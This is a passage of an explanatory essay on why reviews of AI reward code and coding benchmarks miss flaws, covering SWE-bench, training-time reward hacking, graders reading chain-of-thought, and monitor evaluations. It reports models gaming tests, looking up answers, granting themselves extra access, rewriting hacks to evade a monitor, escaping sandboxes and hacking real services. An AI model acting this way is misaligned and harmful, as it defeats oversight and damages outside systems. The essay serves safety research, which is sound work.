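Human review gives a larger gap, but it measures more than whether the code works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. This estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. They rejected patches for poor style as well as for code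 that did not work, so the result does not mean that half the passing patches were wrong.

METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because an overly strict test affects the results only when a correct patch fails it, and most failed patches may be wrong.

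Lenient tests were a known problem long before language models could write patches. Wu and colleagues describe older repair programs that generated many candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests. In one study of such programs, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A longer search gives a program more chances to find both correct patches and wrong ones that pass.

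### Answers the model could remember or look up

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that some of the answers were in models' training data, since the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting with a particular name that the description did not give. The model's written reasoning included the name, which came from a later version of the software.

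OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had seen this material, but not how much that raised their scores.

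An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), found that models given only the issue could name the file that needed repair with up to 76% accuracy. Some of those answers could have been good guesses, since an issue may mention the part of the software that failed.

An overly strict test can also reward memorization. If it accepts only the original repair, a model that remembers that repair can pass while a model that works out a different correct solution fails.

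In 2025, users discovered that models could sometimes look up the answer instead of remembering it. The models' copy of the project still contained parts of its later history, including the human-written fix, and some models had looked there. The benchmark's maintainers called this an ordinary bug. They had tried to remove the later history but missed some of it, and they released corrected versions.

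The maintainers said the bug had affected a tiny fraction of runs. Critics replied that the team had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. The maintainers had read many runs without noticing the problem and believed only recent models had begun to exploit it. The main questions in the 2024 review would not have exposed it either, because they covered the descriptions and tests, not the files around them.

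Outside evaluators can close this route themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version that deletes all project history dated after the issue and blocks internet access.

Without such limits, the problem can be much larger. In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor studied runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and reported that the model found the finished repair on the public web in 57% of them and in the project history in 9%. A copied repair normally works, so the tests correctly accept it, but the score is no longer evidence that the model can repair software by itself.

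### Flaws in other agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems into two kinds. A benchmark has outcome validity if passing the grading code means the agent did the task. It has task validity if doing the task requires the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Lenient tests violate outcome validity, and answers the agent can access violate task validity.

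The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The errors ran in both directions:

| Benchmark | Type of flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Credit for doing nothing when a request is impossible | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Grading tests within the agent's reach | Up to 100% with no task solved |
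| KernelBench | Too little variety in the test inputs | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites that changed after release | 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks. The designers had included impossible requests to test whether agents would refuse them, but the grading code could not distinguish a refusal from inaction.

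Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, during its development. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. The checklist includes running a trivial agent, which takes little effort and would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench.

### The replacement had similar faults

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes every task as "human-verified". Within a day, a post titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* criticized the recommendation. A commenter on the post who had checked the whole set estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

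OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

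The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to memory or lucky guesses.

This time OpenAI counted lenient tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-led review in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. This is a reason to be cautious about using AI reviewers alone to check reward code, where lenient tests are the greater danger. Both figures could be too low, because nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

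Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues found that their method strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for a similar share of a 150-task sample from the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI did not name another replacement. OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, rather than tests adapted from old repairs. SWE-bench's team had released ProgramBench, in which models must build whole programs from scratch, in May 2026.

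Other researchers are reusing the old tasks more carefully. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark published in October for judging how well models write tests, drew on 1,144 existing tasks, including all 731 public ones from SWE-Bench Pro. Its developers used a language model to screen out tasks whose tests were weak or tied to one solution. They then collected correct and incorrect patches for each remaining task, to check whether a set of tests accepts the correct ones and rejects the incorrect ones. The same method could measure how often a reward function rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones, though only for the wrong solutions someone had thought to include.

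## Reward code in AI training: what developers have disclosed

Weak tests like those in SWE-bench Verified do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from the bad patches they accept. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed mistakes in how they had graded models during training. Anthropic was already checking its training environments with software and human reviewers, but flawed ones got through. OpenAI had a policy against the mistake it made, and discovered the mistake only after building a tool that searched past training runs.

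### How a rare trick becomes a habit

If a model stumbles on a trick that scores as well as an honest solution, training rewards both equally, so the model can come to use the trick more often. How often it does so depends partly on whether it can also solve the task honestly.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a model has two tasks. It can never solve the first honestly, and at the start it solves the second honestly 10% of the time. It initially tries a trick once in 1,000 attempts. Each round of training makes every kind of successful attempt, honest or not, 1.5 times as common relative to failures.

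| Rounds of training | Impossible task: trick | Solvable task: honest solution | Solvable task: trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 86% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 99% | 1% |

The trick takes over on the impossible task because nothing else scores. On the solvable task, the honest solution spreads as fast as the trick, so it stays 100 times as common. In real training, the honest solution may not keep that lead, because a trick that always works will spread faster than an honest method that works half the time.

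Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments in which a model can cheat, and environments it cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. Overly strict tests, the main fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, are therefore dangerous in training too, since cheating may be the only way to score if the tests reject every honest answer.

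### What the checks on Mythos Preview missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the checks on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers. Before training, Anthropic evaluated the environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It also ran a separate evaluation for environments that might reward a model for gaining power or resources. No environment scored highly, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. During training, automated monitors examined the model's attempts.

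The first evaluation led Anthropic to fix many problems. But the company had not measured how effective the evaluation was, and knew that some flawed environments had gone undetected and been used in training.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two problems with the model. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments that did mention one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved version of the model and changed the environments.

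Anthropic does not say what its earlier evaluation concluded about those environments. The evaluation most likely missed the flaws. A reviewer could easily approve a rule that rewards a model for admitting uncertainty and not foresee that the model would start adding caveats to everything.

Anthropic knew about some other reward hacking and partly tolerated it. The monitors detected hacks of a kind familiar from earlier training runs, and Anthropic says it reduced their direct effects without eliminating them. As a backup, it used inoculation prompting, which describes a shortcut as permissible in a task's instructions and is meant to stop a model that learns the shortcut from misbehaving more widely.

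When Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, it knew about these hacks but not how they would affect the model's behavior in real use. Balancer had similarly known about a rounding error but not how severe it was. In use, the model sometimes worked around obstacles in ways it should not have, such as by giving itself more access when blocked. Anthropic thinks this was mostly an accidental side effect of training, but accepts that successful reward hacks may have contributed.

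### A catch rate for known hacks

Anthropic also tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. Most software audits lack a measured catch rate like this. But the rate applies to monitoring during training, not to the review beforehand, and only to hacks that someone had already thought of.

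The monitor did not reliably detect hacks in which the model did only the part of a task that would earn points, or a hack in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. These hacks are hard to spot because they look like ordinary work. The monitor also mistook one attempted hack for inefficient use of a tool. It ignored another because an inoculation prompt, itself a safeguard, had described the behaviour as permissible.

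Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to spot. With one attempt at each, the model cut detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor would still have rated every hack as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for a severe rating.

Anthropic does not train its models against the monitor, so it considers the second test unrealistically harsh. Lowering a model's score during training whenever the monitor raised an alarm would give the model that kind of practice at evading detection. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that selecting against the hacks a developer sees may push a model towards hacks the developer does not see. Anthropic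 says that when it detects a hack, it looks for the cause and repairs the environment or the reward.

### A month without changes

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and it has been building monitoring tools since then. The tools grew from a handful of automated classifiers into a system that reviews all environments before and during training. By spring 2026, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged.

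In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Its staff rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every reward and environment must follow. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and it had to pass a new certification before it could return to training.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacks, broken tasks and configuration errors, so the share with exploitable rewards was probably smaller. But Anthropic acknowledges that its checks still miss some flawed environments.

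Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Suppose 100 environments are flawed, the monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those warnings. The monitors miss 10 and the reviewers let through another 18, so 28 flawed environments stay in use. In this example, a stricter rule for dismissing warnings would help more than a better monitor. Anthropic says it is tightening its own rule.

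In some of these cases, the review before training may well have worked as intended until someone overruled it. A developer that counted only the flaws its software missed would overestimate how well the whole process worked.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during security evaluations in an outside organisation's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

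Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were part of the cause, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones. Either a model had hacked the environment during a training run, or reviewers had found it to be hackable. Anthropic then gave this model security tests in which another AI model simulated the computers it was using.

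The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and others. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing as serious in the same security tests, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

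This is good evidence that heavy exposure to hackable rewards can make a model dangerous well beyond the tasks it trained on. It does not show how much harm a few flawed environments do among many sound ones, the usual situation. In earlier research with Claude Sonnet 4 models, Anthropic deliberately produced misaligned models, but small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model misbehave consistently or subtly. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the amount of exposure.

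The experiment also does not prove that reward hacking caused the July incidents. Anthropic partly blames the setup of the tests, because the model had been told it had no internet access and may have doubted that the systems it found were real.

### Graders that could read private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of cheating because models sometimes state their intentions there. If the grading code also receives the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out those signs while it continues to cheat. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says that the company had demonstrated this effect in earlier research and had a policy against grading the reasoning directly.

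Both companies did it by accident. The figures below come from their own accounts and from Redwood Research, except the last, which comes from a summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) by Webull, a trading platform.

| Models | Share of training attempts with reasoning exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, second error | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
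| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other OpenAI models | 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |

The 8% was concentrated in operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic traced its leaks to several configuration errors in software that had become messy over time. The second error affected three models before Anthropic disclosed it. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first error, which would have protected Mythos Preview.

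OpenAI's mistake also lasted through several models. It affected GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found it with a new automated system that scans training runs for cases where a model's reasoning was graded.

Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake, noting that its models readily described their bad intentions in their reasoning. The praise was reasonable given what outsiders could see, but they could not see what the graders were reading.

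There is no record that either company effectively checked for this flaw before the affected training runs. OpenAI had a policy, but that alone would not reveal a configuration error. Anthropic's description of its pre-training evaluation mentions reward hacks and inconsistent instructions, but not access to reasoning. In the case of Claude Opus 4, an earlier model whose reasoning was also exposed, Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid the practice. That case is closer to a known flaw that the company tolerated.

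Anthropic added technical safeguards against such leaks during the April freeze. According to Webull, it now aims to keep them below 0.1% of attempts.

### What a sample of 100 would have found

Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random examples of the reward code's inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, but the same check would be much less likely to catch smaller leaks.

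| Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.7% | 94% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A reviewer would need to read about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of catching a leak that affects 0.1% of them, which is Anthropic's target. Software could do better, and Redwood Research suggests changing the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the score changes.

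Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works. A reviewer would also have needed to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there.

Still, this flaw is unusually easy to test for because the rule is exact: the score must not depend on the private reasoning. Someone looking for reward hacks has no equally exact rule for what counts as doing a task honestly.

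### What outsiders have examined

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its account about a week before Redwood published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI that accidentally letting graders see the models' reasoning during training probably did little damage. OpenAI's main evidence was that this had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a test of how well their reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant.

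The reviewer points out that both results could miss a rare but important effect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average scores barely changed.

The review gives the share of all attempts involved as 0.015%, but the correct figure is 0.0015% (0.1% of 1.5%), or about one in 67,000. The lower figure makes the scenario less worrying, though it could still involve a lot of training if the run was large. OpenAI did not publish the size of the run because it considers it commercially sensitive.

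The review was useful because OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. But the reviewer assessed a written account and had to trust OpenAI about the evidence behind it. The reviewer wrote that the account would be "absolutely not convincing" if readers assumed that OpenAI had reported only what helped its case.

METR has done several reviews with more access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also received nonpublic evidence. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying what had happened to the reasoning of Opus 4, so outside review has sometimes revealed facts about training.

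A later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was more limited. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

None of these reviews was about reward code, and neither was METR's work on Anthropic's newest models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's tests of how far the models could automate AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on the next version's capabilities, but capability tests can't identify which scoring rule in training produced the behavior they show.

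The companies' own staff and software caught the flaws in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 Thinking, so outsiders know most about the companies that look for flaws and publish what they find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, provided it isn't leaving out the worst. A company that disclosed nothing might have better reward code, or it might not have looked for flaws.

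Outside access may be improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. If this kind of access includes the grading code, outsiders could read the code and try to cheat it.

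Outside reviewers of reward code would have more difficulty publishing what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Developers would probably raise the same objection to publishing details of their reward code, because it shows how they train their models.

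## How far the lessons of software audits apply to reward functions

Flawed reward code can teach a model to cheat, and some researchers hope that flawless reward code would also discourage scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to protect aims of its own. This hope depends on showing that the reward code has no exploitable flaws, which the record of software audits suggests is very hard. But AI training differs from a lending protocol or a voting system in several ways, some of which help the developer.

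### Why ungameable training might discourage scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares several kinds of model that could score well in training. A "training saint" wants the thing that training rewards. A training-gamer understands the training process and aims for a high score. Some training-gamers want the score for its own sake, while a schemer wants it as a step towards gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train a model that was somewhat more capable than a human, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation.

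Suppose a developer wants to reward a model for collecting gold coins, but the grading code also counts brass ones. A model that studies the grading will collect both and outscore one that pursues only gold, so training favours the first. If the code counted only gold, the two would score the same. A scheming model might even score slightly lower, because it uses some of its reasoning to make long-term plans and look for chances to carry them out.

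This is the argument for making training environments impossible to game, so that a model that studies the grading earns no more reward than one that simply does the task. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation as saying that "just fix the RL envs" (the reinforcement learning environments) is a large fraction of Shavit's remaining hope for aligning AI by ordinary methods.

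Even perfect grading would give the same score to a model that wants to do the task and a schemer that behaves well in training to serve some other long-term aim. Carlsmith explains that many long-term aims would give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas only a few specific aims amount to wanting to do the task. If training chose at random among models with equal scores, it would usually choose a schemer. Carlsmith is wary of this step because people manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Still, equal scores do not establish what a model wants. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise warns that models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently after release, depending on their motives.

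Anthropic's experiment training a model on 80 flawed environments fits this caution. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that the model sought reward on the task in front of it and did not seem inclined to pursue reward beyond that. In Carlsmith's terms, the flawed environments produced a training-gamer but not a schemer. This is direct evidence that flawed environments cause reward-seeking, but their link to scheming is still mostly theoretical.

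### The argument from audits

The venture capital firm Forgepoint Capital makes the comparison with security explicitly in *Reward hacking and the limits of targeted detection*. It points out that developers can award no points to any shortcut they predict. The remaining shortcuts are unexpected, so catching them "starts to look a lot like a security problem".

If the comparison holds, the failures of software audits support an argument against relying on ungameable training. This version is a reconstruction, not any one author's:

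1. To make training ungameable, a developer must know that no exploit is within the policy's reach.
2. The developer can learn this only from a review.
3. Reviewers of software often miss serious flaws, even in small programs that guard a lot of money.
4. Reward code is at least as hard to review as that software.
5. Training will find and reinforce the flaws that reviewers miss.
6. Therefore a clean review cannot show that training is ungameable.

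Premise 1 is true if "ungameable" means having no exploitable flaws, but developers may not need to meet that standard. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued that models only need to conclude that cheating is not worth attempting. As with policing, developers could achieve this by catching and punishing most attempts, and by setting traps in environments where models had cheated before. Another commenter replied that this works less well as models get smarter. In that commenter's view, cheating is not a distinct category of behaviour, and a clever model will work out from a few rewarded shortcuts which others would be rewarded.

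The reply is a serious objection to relying on deterrence alone, because a model that can tell which environments are unwatched has no reason to hold back in them. But the first reader is right that the goal need not be perfection. One flawed environment among thousands may do little harm, unlike the missing check that cost Euler's depositors about $197 million. Carlsmith also argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that rewarding a model for some cheating would not necessarily make it try to seize power, but regards this as an open question.

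Premise 2 leaves out formal proof, which could replace some of the reading for small graders. It also leaves out what developers learn by watching the policy during training, although by then the policy may already be learning from the flaws.

The audit record supports premise 3, although nobody has measured well how often reviewers miss exploitable flaws. The best rough estimate, from audit contests, is that dozens of competing reviewers missed about 40% of them.

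Whether premise 4 holds depends on the task. Grading code is often short, and a reviewer can run it repeatedly on answers known to be right or wrong. But the reviewer usually has no exact definition of doing the task honestly, and may have very little time for each task. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. That is about half an hour per task, compared with weeks for a typical smart contract audit. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found 23 whose tests still accepted a wrong patch.

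Science tasks did better. AI agents tried to cheat on 61 tasks from a set called Terminal-Bench-Science and failed every time. But when Rajan slightly altered the reference answers, some graders proved too lenient in a way the attacks had not revealed.

### How often training meets a rare flaw

Premise 5 depends partly on the number of attempts. In a made-up example, a policy finds a certain flaw by chance once in every 100,000 attempts. The table compares a reviewer who makes 100 attempts with a policy that trains for a million episodes, each one attempt at a task.

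| Who is searching | Attempts at the flawed grader | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the policy's hit rate | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Reviewer with 1,000 times that hit rate | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Policy, if every environment shares the flaw | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| Policy, if only one environment in 10,000 has it | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The policy is almost certain to hit a flaw that every environment shares. The ordinary reviewer will almost certainly miss it, and would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Skill helps a great deal, because a reviewer who reads the code will not try things at random, but even the much better reviewer in the table misses the flaw more than a third of the time.

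In the last row, the policy spreads a million episodes over 10,000 environments, so each grader gets only 100 attempts. Reviewers should spend most of their time on shared code, such as a common program that runs the tests, because flaws there are the most dangerous: they are exposed to attempts from every environment that uses the code.

Finding a flaw also matters more in training than in a search by thieves. Trail of Bits could not tell whether anyone could profit from Balancer's bad rounding, and a thief would have faced the same question. A policy doesn't have to work this out, because training reinforces any behavior that increases its reward.

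Some evidence suggests that rewarded mistakes reach models in this way. Rajan examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train an open coding model. All had passed their tests but differed from the reference repair. One AI reviewer judged 60 of them wrong, and a second agreed on 56 of those and judged another 32 wrong. No person checked the reviewers' judgments. One solution recognised the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a prepared table.

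The effect of such mistakes on the trained model is less clear. Rajan cites an experiment on simple programming tasks in which leaky tests changed results on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points. That experiment measured programming ability, so it provides little evidence about whether the model became more willing to cheat.

Models also don't exploit every flaw they could. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that researchers had trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. Premise 5 is therefore too strong if applied to every flaw, but it is a reasonable expectation for flaws that are common across environments and easy to find.

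### More environments and stronger policies

An auditor usually reads one codebase, while a training run may use thousands of environments. Epoch AI reports that a coding environment often contains only one task, so a developer needs almost as many environments as coding tasks.

If each of 10,000 environments has only a 0.1% chance of remaining flawed after review, about ten will still be flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that every environment is sound is about 0.005%. For a 95% chance that all are sound, reviewers could leave a flaw in only about one environment in 200,000. Mowshowitz thinks developers could cut the share of hackable environments from 10% to 1%, but never to zero. The 10% includes environments that Anthropic flagged for other problems, but the conclusion still holds.

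Developers also buy environments from outside vendors. An anonymous commentator on the data industry told Mowshowitz that Anthropic had paused some of these purchases because the products were so poor. This is hearsay, though it fits Anthropic's account of environments arriving faster than its staff could vet them.

Stronger models make old reviews less reliable. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, Rajan originally counted 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that accepted wrong patches, but has revised the count to 11 because in three cases the supposedly wrong patch was the correct repair. Given the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got wrong patches accepted on 28 or 29 of the tasks in each of three runs, and on 35 different tasks across all three. The tests had not changed, so Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

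A review can also become inadequate within a single training run as the policy learns. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of two models, warns that a policy may discover shortcuts that the screening before training missed.

Eventually, policies may surpass the people who review their environments. Carlsmith suggests that developers could then rely on slightly weaker AI models that they already trust, running many copies or giving them more time. But this may fail if the gap in ability is large. Carlsmith compares that case to asking a giant team of average online workers to evaluate research in string theory.

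### What makes reward code easier to protect

Developers can record everything a policy does in training, including every attempt and its score, whereas Zcash's designers deliberately made such a record impossible. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes auditing these training logs every one to three days, with each round covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in 147 environments.

Software checked for impossible results, such as a session with two final scores, and for signs that the model had read the grader's files. It also checked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often mean that a constant answer earns points. The researchers reconstructed the model's work in the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, about 440 per round, to see what it had actually done. They chose high-scoring sessions because a successful hack is most likely to appear there.

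Reviewers can miss incidents if they don't search all the logs. When Anthropic looked for incidents in which its models had reached the internet, its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reward hacks would be harder to find this way because they don't leave traces as obvious as the web addresses that internet access leaves.

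Developers can also repair a flaw and retrain the model from an earlier version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, whereas a protocol's owners often can't change its code or recover the money. But the repair may be faulty. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote to block cheating also rejected the correct solution. An AI judge rated seven hackable tasks as fixed, but only one was. Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions by running each new test on both a correct and an incorrect solution.

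The harm a model does before its release is often reversible, but not always. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. A developer can discard the models that did this, but that doesn't undo the break-ins.

The developer's last advantage is that it can ask the likely attacker, the current model, to look for flaws in its own training environments. Balancer's auditors had no such access to the people who later stole from it. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 had AI agents try to hack the environments before training, fixed the flaws the agents found, and repeated the process. Rajan cites a similar project that cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

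### When a model knows of a flaw but does not use it

Logs are much more useful for detecting that a policy has stumbled on a flaw in its reward function than that it has noticed one and deliberately left it alone. Stumbling on a flaw leaves a trace, typically a high score for work that doesn't deserve it, while restraint may leave no trace except what the policy writes in its reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* discusses a related strategy called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it. By extension, if a developer asked a scheming model to search for flaws, the model could report the minor ones and keep quiet about the rest. The developer would then lose much of the benefit of having access to the attacker.

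In EleutherAI's tests, Qwen could find far more exploits than it used unprompted, so a low rate of cheating in the logs is poor evidence that a model is unaware of the flaws. A model can leave exploits unused without scheming, and nobody has suggested that Qwen was scheming.

A model's written reasoning can fill part of this gap. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model wrote openly about maximising its reward and wanting to pass. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* notes that the reasoning of current models contains no traces of scheming in ordinary training environments. This holds even for a DeepSeek model whose developers had put no pressure on its reasoning to look harmless. That is reassuring about those models, but it would be less so for a model that had learned to hide its intentions or could plan without writing anything down.

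A flaw that the model never exploits doesn't distort training directly, because it earns no reward. It does harm later if the developer takes the clean logs as proof that the grader is sound and reuses the grader for a model more willing to exploit the flaw. A scheming model may not need a flaw, since it can earn every point by doing the task properly, and no review of reward code could detect such a model.

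### What to ask of a review

The audit record is strongest as evidence against treating a review as certification. Balancer's users could see that respected firms had reviewed its pools, but not that those firms had left the crucial question unresolved. A certificate for reward code would have the same weakness, and it would become less reliable as models grew stronger. A more useful report would list the exact code reviewed, the model that attacked it, the number of attempts, and the share of planted flaws that the reviewers found. This recommendation is an inference from the software cases, since no one has tested such a certificate for reward code.

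The case for reviews is much stronger when they are meant to reduce risk. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests improving the reward, limiting what the model can do, and removing bad tasks. Some of these measures work even if nobody has predicted a particular hack. Preventing a model from editing its tests blocks a whole class of cheating. A developer can also drop a doubtful task without proving that a model could exploit it, just as Balancer could have rounded in the pool's favour without knowing whether the rounding error was dangerous.

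Formal proof suits small graders with exact rules. If the task is to prove a theorem, a proof checker can grade the answer and is very hard to fool, although someone still has to state the right theorem. For other tasks, developers could try to prove narrower properties, such as that the policy cannot alter the grading code or that the score does not depend on the policy's private reasoning. They cannot prove that a high score always reflects honest work unless they define honest work exactly. As libcrux showed, they would also have to check the code around the grader that the proofs do not cover.

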